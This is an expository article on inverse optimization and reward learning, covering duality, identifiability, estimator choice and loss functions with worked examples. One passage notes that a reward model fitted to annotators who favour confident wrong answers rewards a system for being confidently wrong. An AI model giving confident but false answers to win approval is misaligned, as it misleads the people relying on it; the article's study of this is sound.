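# Inverse optimization and reward learning when the model is wrong

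## Inferring an objective from observed decisions

Inverse optimization, a branch of operations research (the mathematical study of planning and allocation), takes one or more observed decisions and computes an objective or constraints that would make them the best available, or nearly so. Ordinary optimization starts with the objective and constraints and computes the best decision. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) surveys applications in transport, health care and power systems, where analysts estimate drivers' route preferences from the routes they take, or clinical priorities from past treatments.

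In reward learning, the corresponding part of AI research, researchers infer from human behaviour or judgements what an AI system should pursue. The basic difficulty in both fields is that the observer usually sees only a person's choice, which depends on what the person wants, which options are open, and how well the person picks among them. To infer what the person wants, the observer has to make assumptions about everything else, and those assumptions are usually false to some degree.

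### The forward problem and the inverse problem

The *forward problem* is the optimization problem that the observer assumes the person is solving: choose x from a feasible set X so as to maximize an objective with weights θ. The *feasible set* contains every option open to the person, and constraints such as a budget or a time limit describe it. The weights fix how much each component of the decision counts. (Many papers minimize costs instead of maximizing value, which flips signs and changes nothing else.)

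In the *inverse problem*, the observer knows X, sees a decision, and looks for weights under which no other option in X beats that decision. Usually many weights qualify, and they form the *consistent set*, which operations researchers also call the inverse-feasible set.

Chan and colleagues distinguish two uses of inverse optimization. A transport planner who sets tolls so that a desired traffic pattern becomes the drivers' best choice is solving a design problem, which has no true objective to recover. An analyst who wants to know what drivers care about is solving an estimation problem, and can get the answer wrong because the drivers already have some objective.

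### A worked example

Suppose someone has four free hours to split between two activities, neither of which can take more than three. Write x1 and x2 for the hours, and θ1 and θ2 for the value of an hour of each:

maximize θ1·x1 + θ2·x2
subject to x1 + x2 ≤ 4, x1 ≤ 3, x2 ≤ 3, x1 ≥ 0, x2 ≥ 0.

This is a *linear program* because the objective is a weighted sum and every constraint is a linear inequality. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number does not change which decisions are optimal, so the convention θ1 + θ2 = 1 fixes the scale. It also excludes θ = 0, which would make every feasible decision optimal.

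The person chooses (3,1), three hours of the first activity and one of the second. The feasible set is a five-sided region, and a linear objective over such a region reaches its maximum at some corner. So (3,1) is optimal exactly when it does at least as well as each of the other four corners.

| Other corner | Its value | (3,1) does at least as well when |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 3θ1 + θ2 ≥ 0, so θ1 ≥ −0.5 |
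| (3,0) | 3θ1 | θ2 ≥ 0, so θ1 ≤ 1 |
| (1,3) | θ1 + 3θ2 | θ1 ≥ θ2, so θ1 ≥ 0.5 |
| (0,3) | 3θ2 | 3θ1 ≥ 2θ2, so θ1 ≥ 0.4 |

The comparisons with (3,0) and (1,3) show that θ1 lies between 0.5 and 1, and the choice gives no further information about it. Someone who barely prefers the first activity picks (3,1), and so does someone who sees almost no value in the second but has an hour left over.

Comparing corners gets hopeless in larger problems, because their number can grow exponentially. Duality offers a way around this. Every linear program has a companion, its *dual*, which puts a price of zero or more on each constraint. With λ0 as the price of the four-hour limit and λ1 and λ2 as the prices of the two three-hour caps, the dual of the example is:

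minimize 4λ0 + 3λ1 + 3λ2
subject to λ0 + λ1 ≥ θ1, λ0 + λ2 ≥ θ2, and all prices ≥ 0.

Any prices that satisfy these inequalities give an upper limit on the value the person can reach. At the optimum the two programs have equal values, which is called *strong duality*. An equivalent test is *complementary slackness*: a constraint with room to spare must have price zero, and an activity that gets any time must satisfy its dual inequality with equality. A feasible decision is optimal if and only if some prices satisfy the dual inequalities and pass this test.

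Now apply it to (3,1). The second activity takes one hour out of a possible three, so λ2 = 0. Both activities get some time, so θ1 = λ0 + λ1 and θ2 = λ0. Prices cannot be negative, hence θ2 ≥ 0 and θ1 ≥ θ2, which is the same answer as before, without a list of corners. (To check with numbers: weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give λ0 = 0.3 and λ1 = 0.4, and both programs then have the value 2.4.)

Geometrically, the weights are λ0 times (1,1) plus λ1 times (1,0), where the two vectors are the coefficients of the constraints that *bind* at (3,1), meaning those with no slack. Ahuja and Orlin (1998), in *Inverse Optimization, Part I*, showed that, in general, the consistent set of a linear program is all nonnegative combinations of the binding constraints' coefficient vectors. These combinations form a cone, which *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (2026) still gives as the standard description.

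### Why the inverse of a linear program is a linear program

The observer knows the constraints and the decision, so only the weights and the prices are unknown. The conditions above are linear in these unknowns, so linear equations and inequalities describe the consistent set.

Choosing one set of weights from all those consistent with the observed decisions requires a further rule. The classical approach starts from a prior guess and takes the consistent weights closest to it. Ahuja and Orlin (2001), in *Inverse Optimization*, proved that this search is itself a linear program if distance means the sum of the absolute changes in the weights, or the largest single change. For the sum, a standard substitution removes the absolute values by writing each change as α − β, with both parts nonnegative, and minimizing the total of α + β.

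If the observer's prior guess was (0.3, 0.7), the closest consistent weights are (0.5, 0.5), a total change of 0.4. If the guess was (0.8, 0.2), it is already consistent, so the method returns it unchanged. The observation rules out some weights, and the prior guess determines which of the remaining weights the method returns. Reading a single estimate as a measurement of the person therefore gives it too much credit, because a different guess could have produced a different estimate from the same choice.

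Ahuja and Orlin's 1998 paper also shows that the dual of this inverse problem is almost the original forward problem. The dual keeps only the binding constraints, allows each variable to move at most one unit from the observed decision, and maximizes the guessed objective. With the guess (0.3, 0.7), the best point in that small region is (2,2), worth 2.0, against 1.6 for (3,1). The gap of 0.4 is exactly the total change in the weights. (Requiring the weights to sum to one doesn't affect the distance in this case.) The amount by which the observer must revise the guess equals the most that a small move away from the person's decision could gain under the guessed weights.

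The 2001 paper also covers problems other than linear programs. If a forward problem can be solved in polynomial time for every linear objective, so can its inverse, under the same two distances. The proof uses the ellipsoid method, a general-purpose algorithm, so it shows that an efficient method exists but does not give one tailored to the particular problem.

All of this assumes that the constraints are known. If the observer has to infer the limits as well as the weights, unknown dual variables multiply unknown limits, and the problem is no longer linear. Chan and colleagues show how to make it solvable again by adding binary variables, though the resulting program is of a harder kind.

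### From one perfect decision to many imperfect ones

Optimization researchers first became interested in this problem through work on roads and earthquakes. *On an instance of the inverse shortest paths problem* (Burton and Toint, 1992) considers planners who estimate the cost of each road but know that the cost "in the user's mind" often differs. They observe some of the routes drivers take, and the method changes the estimated costs as little as possible, measured by squared differences, to make those routes the lowest-cost ones between their endpoints. This requires each observed route to cost no more than any alternative. There can be exponentially many alternatives, so the algorithm adds constraints only as it finds violations.

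Burton and Toint applied the same formulation to seismology, where the "roads" are cells of rock and the observations are arrival times of earthquake waves. The first wave to arrive takes the fastest path, which is close to a law of physics. Researchers in inverse optimization carried this premise over to people mostly unchanged, although for drivers it is an assumption.

Ahuja and Orlin then brought the scattered results on paths, assignments, cuts and network flows into the linear-programming framework above. At about the same time, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the same question for sequential decisions in AI in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The two literatures developed in parallel, with what Chan and colleagues call "limited cross-pollination".

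The early methods required a perfect explanation, typically of a single decision, which made them fragile. If the person in the example had chosen (2,1), leaving an hour unused, no constraint would bind. The only consistent weights would be zero, which the scale convention excludes, so the method would return nothing.

The emphasis shifted with Keshavarz and colleagues (2011), Bertsimas and colleagues (2015) and Aswani and colleagues (2018), who studied people solving a problem repeatedly under changing conditions, such as different prices or traffic. They looked for the objective that best fits the whole record, using a loss function to penalize misfit. *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference* (2026) contrasts these models with classical ones because they allow for decisions that no parameters in the chosen family would make optimal. When Mohajerin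 Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues proposed their own version in *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information* (2015), they knew of only three earlier papers in the field.

### Sequential decisions and human comparisons

Many decisions come in sequences, where each one affects what is possible next. The usual model is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). It consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ that shrinks later rewards. A *policy* assigns an action to every state. Under the best policy, the value v of a state s satisfies

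v(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s,a) + γ · Σ p(s′|s,a) · v(s′) ],

which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the action is likely to lead, for the best available action. In this forward problem the options are policies and the reward function r plays the part of θ. An MDP also has a linear-programming form, so the reasoning about prices and slack carries over.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers the reward function from observed behaviour. Ng and Russell characterized all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal and found far too many, as in the two-activity example. They proposed using a linear program to pick the reward that separates the observed policy most sharply from the alternatives. Like Ahuja and Orlin's prior guess, this margin breaks the tie using a criterion that doesn't come from the observed behaviour. IRL also needs a *behavioural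 model*, a rule for how rewards turn into actions. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), the most common ones are perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality (better actions are exponentially more likely, but mistakes happen) and a related rule called causal entropy maximisation.

The reward learning used to train language models mostly relies on judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *RENEW* (2026) traces to Christiano and colleagues in 2017 and Ouyang and colleagues in 2022, a person compares two outputs and marks the better one. A *reward model*, usually a neural network, learns to give each output a score that accounts for these marks. The standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model:

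probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If options A and B have equal reward scores, A is chosen half the time. A gap of 1 in A's favor raises that to about 73%, and a gap of 2 to about 88%. Training is then logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it. This is the binary logit model of consumer choice used in economics, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains. In operations research terms, each comparison is an observed decision with a feasible set of two options and a fixed rule for errors.

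The comparisons often come from many people, though. The same survey points out that pooling their answers produces one score that depends on who was sampled and how the loss function weighs their disagreements, not a neutral "human preference". The forward problem has a single θ, which may not describe any one person.

### How the observer can be wrong

Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues name three kinds of imperfect information, and they expect all three in real applications.

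The true objective may lie outside the family that the observer searches. Suppose the person with four free hours likes a balanced day and actually maximizes the product x1·x2, so the best choice is (2,2). A linear objective with θ1 = 0.5 explains this choice perfectly, since every point on the line between (3,1) and (1,3) ties for best under those weights. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues observe that a wrong family typically leaves some misfit in the data. That seems right for a long record of decisions made under varied conditions, but one decision, or many under the same conditions, may show no misfit.

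Measurement noise makes the recorded decision differ from the one the person made. For example, the log might show (3.2, 1), which is infeasible, or (2.8, 1.1), which is feasible but not optimal under any weights.

Bounded rationality means that a person chooses imperfectly because of limited attention, computing power or skill in carrying out a plan. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues model it as a tolerance δ, meaning that the person accepts any choice whose value is within δ of the best. With weights (0.7, 0.3), the best choice is worth 2.4 and (3,0) is worth 2.1, so someone with a tolerance of 0.3 might pick either. An observer can easily mistake this for noise, which should be filtered out, but a forecast of someone's behaviour should include their habitual lapses.

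These authors assume that the observer knows the constraints, which can also be wrong. If the second activity shuts after one hour, (3,1) is the best choice under any nonnegative weights, including θ1 = 0.1. An observer who doesn't know about the closure still concludes that θ1 is at least 0.5, and watching the person make the same choice a thousand times only strengthens the error. Reward-learning researchers call this choice set misspecification. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) credit Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) with the main study of it.

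In sequential problems, the observer can also be wrong about the environment. Suppose a driver takes a longer route because a bridge on the shorter one often closes. To an observer who knows the roads but thinks the bridge is always open, the driver seems to enjoy the scenery. The observer's error about the probability of closure becomes an error in the inferred reward. Assuming the wrong discount factor can cause a similar error, because an impatient agent and one that dislikes a distant prize may behave the same way.

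Skalse and Abate think more detailed behavioural models can reduce such errors but will never realistically eliminate them. If so, it is useful to know how wrong the inferred objective becomes for a given error in the assumptions.

### Predicting decisions and learning what a person wants

How much this matters depends on what the observer will use the inferred objective for. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues want to predict, and they argue that decisions alone cannot support much more. Applying a strictly increasing transformation to an objective leaves the best decisions unchanged, so no number of observed decisions can distinguish the original objective from the transformed one. *Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives a compatible result for MDPs. It assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features and presents an algorithm that performs as well as the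 expert under that unknown reward, but is not guaranteed to recover it.

This is enough for some purposes. Weights of θ1 = 0.6 and θ1 = 0.9 both predict (3,1), so the difference between them doesn't matter as long as the person's situation stays the same. But suppose each hour of the first activity now requires an extra hour of travel, so that the time limit becomes 2x1 + x2 ≤ 4. The best plan is now (2,0) under θ1 = 0.9 and (0.5,3) under θ1 = 0.6. If the person's true weight is 0.9, the first plan is worth 1.8 to them and the second only 0.75. An assistant using 0.6 would choose the second, even though that weight fitted the earlier choice perfectly.

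Predicting people's choices and helping them differ more as aims when people make mistakes. If someone with weights (0.7, 0.3) often picks (3,0) out of inattention, a good forecaster predicts (3,0), but a good assistant suggests (3,1). Reward models are used for both aims, since developers train them to predict which answer people will prefer and then train a system to produce answers that score highly. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends judging a reward model partly by how accurately it predicts comparisons held back from training. Yet *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that annotators sometimes favour a confident answer that is wrong. A reward model that correctly predicts this habit does better on the accuracy test but also rewards the system for being confidently wrong.

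## Objectives that the decisions cannot tell apart

Suppose the person has exactly the options the observer thinks, maximizes an objective of the assumed form, and never makes a mistake. The observer may still be unable to work out the objective, because different objectives can lead to the same choices. Researchers call an objective *identifiable* if unlimited data of the assumed kind would single it out, up to differences that do not matter. The weights behind (3,1) are not identifiable. Any θ1 from 0.5 to 1 fits, and observing a thousand more evenings under the same conditions would not narrow the range.

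### Why the candidates form a cone

The consistent set is a cone for any objective that is linear in its weights, including the objective of a linear program. *Learning in Inverse Optimization* (Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2023) builds this set from the data. Each alternative that the person passed up gives one inequality whose boundary runs through the origin, so the intersection is a cone however many decisions the observer has seen.

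The zero objective is always consistent with the observed decisions, so no data can rule out a person with no preferences. Only the convention that fixes the objective's scale excludes this case.

That convention can add a hidden assumption. Requiring the weights to sum to one is harmless for (3,1). But someone who dislikes both activities picks (0,0), which only weights of zero or less can explain, and such weights can't sum to one. The observer would wrongly conclude that no weights explain the choice. Requiring the weight vector to have length one avoids this problem, but it makes the search harder because the constraint is curved. Either convention removes only one dimension of uncertainty, so with ten weights, nine can remain.

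### Changes that no choice reveals

Choices among outcomes that involve no risk cannot distinguish an objective from an increasing transformation of it, however much data there is, because both rank the outcomes identically. For example, someone who maximizes 0.7x1 + 0.3x2 and someone who maximizes its cube will make the same choices from any feasible set. An observer who searches only linear objectives rules out the cube by assumption, since the choices provide no evidence against it.

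Choices between gambles reveal more about a person's objective than choices between certain outcomes. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 0.5 and 1 to one person and 0, 0.25 and 1 to another. Both people rank the outcomes in the same order. But if each can have either the middle outcome for certain or a 40% chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst, they choose differently. The gamble has an expected value of 0.4 for both, so the first person takes the middle outcome and the second takes the gamble.

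With an equality constraint, we may also be unable to detect a constant added to every weight. If the person has to fill all four hours, then x1 + x2 = 4, so adding c·(x1 + x2) to the objective adds 4c to the value of every feasible option and leaves their ranking unchanged. Weights of (0.7, 0.3) and (10.7, 10.3) therefore fit the same choices, although the second pair, rescaled to sum to one, is about (0.51, 0.49) and looks like near indifference. The most we can infer from the choices is which weight is larger. The same is true if the person has five hours instead of four, as long as they must fill them all.

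### Picking one candidate

An observer who needs a single estimate has to pick one from the cone. Ahuja and Orlin's rule picks the member nearest to a prior guess, which makes sense if the guess is informative, as a planner's estimate of road costs is. But if the guess lies outside the consistent set, the nearest member is on the boundary, where ties occur. The guess (0.3, 0.7) led to (0.5, 0.5), which makes (3,1), (2,2) and (1,3) equally good, so these weights are consistent with the observed choice but don't predict which of the three will be chosen.

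More data does not always solve this problem. In *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization*, Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues (2026) construct an example of a person who always sets one dial to its maximum and adjusts a second to suit the situation. Weights that value only the first dial are consistent with every decision this person will ever make, but they don't determine how to set the second.

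Two other rules aim for the middle of the cone. *Contextual Inverse Optimization* (Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel, 2021) uses the *circumcenter*, the weights whose largest angle to any consistent weights is as small as possible. The aim is to limit regret, the value lost by acting on the wrong objective, in whatever problem comes next. If the true weights have length one and no two options are more than one unit apart, acting on weights at an angle α (below 90°) from the true weights loses at most sin α. In the running example, the cone stretches from the direction (1,0), at 0°, to (1,1), at 45°. The circumcenter is therefore at 22.5°, and the worst possible loss is about 0.38 out of a maximum of 1.

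Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues prefer the *incenter*, the weights furthest from the cone's boundary. To compute it, they require the chosen option to beat each alternative by at least the distance between the two, and take the shortest weight vector that achieves this. For (3,1), alternatives in the direction of (3,0) force θ2 ≥ 1, and those in the direction of (1,3) force θ1 − θ2 ≥ √2. The shortest vector that satisfies both is about (2.414, 1), which gives θ1 ≈ 0.707 once the weights sum to one. (An observer who measured distance along the segment from 0.5 to 1, instead of by angle, would pick its midpoint, 0.75.)

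With two weights, the circumcenter and the incenter coincide. With three, the normalized consistent set might be a long, thin triangle. The circumcenter is then roughly the center of the smallest circle that covers the triangle, and it can lie on the longest side. The incenter is roughly the center of the largest circle that fits inside the triangle.

The circumcenter protects against the least favourable true weights but assumes the data are correct, whereas the incenter protects against small errors in the data, which would shift the faces of the cone because recorded choices determine them. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues think noisy data are often the real difficulty in practice, and they report experiments in which the incenter did better. They also prove that even one step of finding the circumcenter, locating the consistent weights furthest from a given candidate, is NP-hard, so no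 efficient general method is known. The incenter can be found by solving a convex program, which standard solvers can handle when the options are few enough to list. Fatemi and colleagues also prove an error bound for the incenter.

Besbes and colleagues found that their own rule can fail when it is used repeatedly. Suppose the circumcenter lies on the boundary of the consistent set, and the next problem offers two options that it ranks almost equally. The observer picks the slightly better one, while the person, whose true weights are well away from the boundary, strongly prefers the other. The observer's loss is large, but the correction removes only a thin slice of the consistent set. An adversary can repeat this indefinitely, so the total loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. They fix this by enclosing the consistent set in an elliptical cone and using the center of that cone,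 which keeps the estimate away from the boundary. The total loss then grows only logarithmically.

All these rules depend on something the person never chose. The incenter, for instance, depends on angles, which change with the units. If the observer counts the second activity in half-hours instead of hours, the incenter becomes θ1 ≈ 0.68 after conversion back to hours, even though the person's decisions are the same.

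### Watching the person in different situations

A better way to narrow the range is to observe the person choosing from other feasible sets. Each new decision adds inequalities, and the consistent set becomes the part of the cone that satisfies all of them.

Suppose the person's true weight is θ1 = 0.9, and each hour of the first activity takes t hours in total, where t varies because of travel. The time limit is then t·x1 + x2 ≤ 4, and the person favours the first activity only if θ1 is at least t times θ2.

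| Hours used per hour of the first activity | Choice | Range for θ1 so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3,1) | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | (2,0) | 0.667 to 1 |
| 4 | (1,0) | 0.8 to 1 |
| 12 | (1/12,3) | 0.8 to 0.923 |

Only some kinds of variation help narrow down the weights. If the observer had just extended the evening to five hours, the person would have chosen (3,2), which again shows only that θ1 is at least 0.5. *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference* gives a general requirement. For any wrong weights, the person must have a positive probability of facing conditions in which those weights, and any sufficiently close to them, lead to a different decision from the true weights. The set of weights that fit then shrinks to the true weights as observations accumulate.

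### Identifying a reward from several environments

The same idea applies to sequential decisions. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish ambiguity that more experiments can remove from ambiguity that would remain. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same constant to every state's reward, doesn't change behaviour in any environment. They treat these changes as a choice of units. They also set aside constant rewards, which, like θ = 0, are consistent with any behaviour.

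The rest depends on the experiments. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a spot x. It may care only about x, or it may also value a spot y on the way. The observer can find out by moving the walls. If the agent heads for y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four, then the agent values y, and the observer learns roughly how much compared with x.

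Amin and Singh show how to recover the whole reward function when the observer may design any environment. The first stage gives the agent direct choices between pairs of states, in knockout rounds, until the best and worst states are known. The second stage offers the agent a choice at each remaining state between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. The observer adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent, which reveals that state's reward relative to the best and worst. Since the observer can test all states at once, recovering the rewards of d states to precision ε takes only on the order of log(d/ε) experiments.

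Amin and Singh admit that nobody has this much control in practice. They also tested an observer who can only build walls in a 10 × 10 grid, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With the best single maze and settings they tried, the reward estimate for at least one square was off by more than 5. For observers who can use several mazes, they propose choosing each maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, and prove that this needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best strategy.

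Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly what one environment leaves open for an agent that randomizes. Their agent maximizes reward plus a bonus, scaled by λ, for keeping its actions varied, so it takes every action sometimes and better ones more often. Suppose the observer knows its policy π perfectly. For any choice of a number v(s) for each state, the reward

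r(s,a) = λ·log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · Σ p(s′|s,a) · v(s′)

produces that very policy. With n states and k actions there are nk unknown rewards, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n free. This is the equality-constraint problem again. In the linear-programming form of an MDP, one equation per state balances the agent's arrivals and departures, and the terms in v add multiples of those equations to the objective (a change known as potential shaping).

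The frequency of an action reflects both its immediate reward and the future it leads to, which makes the two hard to separate. Observing a second agent with the same rewards but a different discount factor can separate them, because that agent weighs the future differently. Cao and colleagues prove that two such agents, or two sufficiently different environments, determine the reward up to a constant. Their result also fixes the scale, because the frequency of inferior actions indicates how much the agent loses by taking them. But this inference depends on the assumed rule for how the agent randomizes, so the scale can be wrong if the rule is wrong.

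Cao and colleagues' original condition makes it hard to see whether two environments differ enough. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) restates the condition as a check on the rank of a matrix. Each agent has n unknown state values, and equating the two expressions for the shared reward gives linear equations in these 2n unknowns. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the matrix of coefficients has rank 2n − 1, which leaves one degree of freedom. If only the discount factors differ, identifiability depends on whether the actions differ enough in the states they lead to.

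They also show that some rewards cannot be identified, however many agents are observed. If the weather affects the agent but the agent cannot affect the weather, adding the same bonus to every action on rainy days changes no decision. Similarly, when people compare only language-model answers given to the same prompt, raising the scores of all answers to one prompt by the same amount changes no predicted comparison.

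These results require that the agents share one reward function, which is a strong assumption about two different people, and that the observer know their discount factors. Rolland and colleagues also warn that small errors in estimated transition probabilities can change the result of the rank test, and they offer a separate condition for that case.

### Data that are sufficient for a decision

The observer may not need to identify the objective fully. Rolland and colleagues also give conditions under which any reward that fits two agents produces optimal behaviour in a third environment, even if it isn't the true reward. For linear programs, Bennouna, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *Data Informativeness in Linear Optimization under Uncertainty*, ask which measurements of an unknown objective would be enough to find the best decision. Their example is a city planning the cheapest subway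 route between two points. Surveying a possible section takes months, but if both endpoints are in the north, the city can skip sections far to the south.

In their setup, the decision-maker knows the feasible set and a range that contains the weights. Each measurement gives the exact value of one weighted sum of the unknown weights. A dataset is *sufficient* if it determines the set of best decisions for all weights in the range. They prove that a dataset is sufficient exactly when its measurements, together with the prior knowledge, cover every direction in which a change in the weights could change the best decision. Equivalently, these directions are the differences between decisions that are each best for some weights in the range.

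If we assume only that both weights are positive in the original evening example, the only corners that can be best are (3,1) and (1,3), which differ by (2,−2). The observer can therefore choose between them by measuring how much more an hour of the first activity is worth than an hour of the second, without learning what either is worth by itself.

Finding the smallest sufficient dataset can be difficult. Bennouna and colleagues solve a mixed-integer program for each direction they add, and restrictions on what can be measured make the selection NP-hard in general. *Learning Decision-Sufficient Representations for Linear Optimization* (2026) relaxes the goal by requiring the data to determine the decision only for the weights that actually occur, not for all conceivable ones. It uses a sample of past cases to learn which measurements will usually be enough. If the second activity is never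 worth more than 0.8 an hour, for example, learning that the first is worth 0.9 is enough to choose between them, but learning that it is worth 0.5 is not.

These methods measure the objective directly, whereas inverse optimization infers it from decisions, but the same test is still useful. An observer can check whether one decision is optimal for the current problem under every objective in the consistent set. For another evening like the first, (3,1) is optimal under all of them. If travel doubles the time required, the best plan switches from (0.5,3) to (2,0) at θ1 = 0.667, in the middle of the range, so the observer needs to know more. Sufficiency holds only for the feasible set in question, so new options can undo it.

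### Reporting the uncertainty

A point estimate does not show this ambiguity. An observer who reports θ1 = 0.75 will recommend (2,0) in the travel problem as confidently as if the person had faced that choice before. Reporting the whole range, 0.5 to 1, shows that the recommendation could be wrong, but not how likely that is.

*Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference* assigns probabilities to the possible weights. The observer starts with a prior distribution over the direction of the weights and a model of how decisions arise, with noise either in the recorded decision or in the weights the person acts on. An algorithm repeatedly proposes new weights and accepts or rejects them according to how well they explain the data. The accepted weights approximate the posterior distribution, from which the observer can report a *credible region*, a set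 that contains the true weights with, say, 95% probability. In simulations on linear and quadratic problems, the regions contained the true weights about as often as their stated probability implied, and they shrank as data accumulated.

The selection problem also arises in the version with noisy weights, where the algorithm first assigns one set of weights to each decision and then treats those weights as observed. If several sets fit a decision, the result depends on which one the algorithm picked, although this effect fades with enough variety in the data.

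When the choices fit several objectives, how the posterior divides probability among them depends on the prior. Suppose the observer has seen only (3,1), without noise, and started with all directions equally likely. The posterior is then the prior restricted to the cone, and it gives a 59% chance that (2,0) is the best plan in the travel problem. If the observer had instead started with all values of θ1 from 0 to 1 equally likely, the chance would be 67%. Repeating the same evening would never bring the two figures closer, but observing one evening with the longer travel time would show whether (2,0) is best.

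## Measuring imperfect fit and learning from noisy decisions

Real records rarely fit any weights exactly. Suppose the person with four free hours chooses (3,1), but the log shows (2.8, 1.0). No nonzero weights explain that point, because it leaves some room in every constraint. The observer has to accept weights that nearly explain the record, and needs a way to measure how closely they fit.

A *loss function* takes a record x and candidate weights θ. It equals zero if x is among the best options under θ, and is positive otherwise. The observer picks the weights with the lowest average loss over the records. Different losses can lead to different weights for the same data, and more data helps only if the loss suits the kind of error in the records.

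### Four losses

Let f(x,θ) be the value of decision x under weights θ, and let each constraint have the form gi(x) ≤ 0 (for the time limit, g(x) = x1 + x2 − 4). We assume f is concave, so extra hours never bring increasing returns, and each gi is convex. The gradient ∇f(x,θ) gives the rate at which value changes as each part of the decision grows. For a linear objective, the gradient is θ.

The oldest of the four losses uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which extend the price test for linear programs to curved objectives. A feasible decision is optimal if some prices λi ≥ 0 satisfy ∇f(x,θ) = Σ λi∇gi(x), with a price of zero on every constraint that has slack. Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd (2011), in *Imputing a Convex Objective Function*, penalize violations of these two conditions. With squared penalties, the loss is:

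KKT loss = min over λ ≥ 0 of ‖∇f(x,θ) − Σ λi∇gi(x)‖² + Σ (λi·gi(x))².

Bertsimas, Gupta and Paschalidis proposed a second loss in *Data-Driven Estimation in Equilibrium Using Inverse Optimization* (2013). It asks how much the person could gain by moving to another option if value kept rising at the rate it has at x:

first-order loss = max over y in X of ∇f(x,θ)·(y − x).

This also works for equilibria such as road traffic, where each driver responds to the others and there may be no single objective to maximize.

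The third, from Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, is the value that the person actually gave up, according to the candidate weights:

suboptimality loss = max over y in X of f(y,θ) − f(x,θ).

The fourth ignores value and measures how far the record lies from the nearest decision that the weights predict. Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015), in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, use

distance loss = min over y optimal under θ of ‖x − y‖².

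For the record (2.8, 1.0), the suboptimality loss is 0.2·θ1 when θ1 is at least 0.5, and 2 − 3.8·θ1 below that.

| θ1 | Best decision | Suboptimality loss | Distance loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | (1,3) | 0.48 | 7.24 |
| 0.5 | any point from (1,3) to (3,1) | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.7 | (3,1) | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | (3,1) | 0.18 | 0.04 |

Both losses are lowest at θ1 = 0.5. The first-order loss also gives 0.5 because, as Chan and colleagues point out, it equals the suboptimality loss when the objective is linear. The KKT loss with squared penalties gives about 0.60. The difference comes only from the squaring, which gives a smaller loss when the price is spread over two constraints than when it is all on one. With absolute values instead of squares, the KKT loss also picks 0.5.

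### How the losses relate

For any feasible record, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues prove that

first-order loss ≥ suboptimality loss ≥ (γ/2) × distance loss.

Here γ measures the curvature of the objective. It is the largest number for which every pair of feasible decisions satisfies

f(y,θ) ≤ f(x,θ) + ∇f(x,θ)·(y − x) − (γ/2)‖y − x‖².

In words, value falls short of a straight-line forecast by at least γ/2 times the squared distance travelled.

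The first inequality comes from dropping the last term, which is never positive. Moving from x to y then gains at most ∇f(x,θ)·(y − x), and taking the maximum over y on both sides gives the result. For the second, we apply the same bound to a move from the best decision x\* to the recorded decision x. Because x\* is best, the slope at x\* toward any feasible point is at most zero. So f(x,θ) is at most f(x\*,θ) − (γ/2)‖x − x\*‖², and rearranging gives the second inequality.

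Suppose x hours of one activity are worth 4x − x², with a cap of three hours. The best choice is two hours, and γ = 2. If the recorded choice is one hour, the slope there is 2 and two more hours are available, so the first-order loss is 2 × 2 = 4. The suboptimality loss is 4 − 3 = 1, and the distance loss is also 1.

With a linear objective, γ is zero, so the second inequality gives no bound on distance. Under weights of (0.51, 0.49), the decision (1,3) is worth only 0.04 less than (3,1), yet the squared distance between them is 8. An observer would therefore judge (1,3) nearly optimal by lost value but a large error by distance.

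The ordering also requires the record to be feasible. An infeasible record such as (3.2, 1) has a higher value than any feasible option when θ1 = 0.7, so its suboptimality loss is negative. Chan and colleagues avoid negative losses by taking the absolute value, which matters once the data are noisy.

### Why observers often avoid the distance loss

If the observer knows the feasible set and the objective is linear in θ, finding the weights with the lowest KKT, first-order or suboptimality loss is a convex problem under mild conditions, which standard solvers handle well. For linear programs, the suboptimality loss leads to another linear program. In the running example, it is

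minimize 4λ0 + 3λ1 + 3λ2 − (θ1·x1 + θ2·x2)
subject to the dual inequalities and θ1 + θ2 = 1.

By duality, the first three terms reach the optimal value, and the rest subtracts the value of the recorded decision. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues also developed a version that guards against overfitting by allowing for data distributions close to the observed one.

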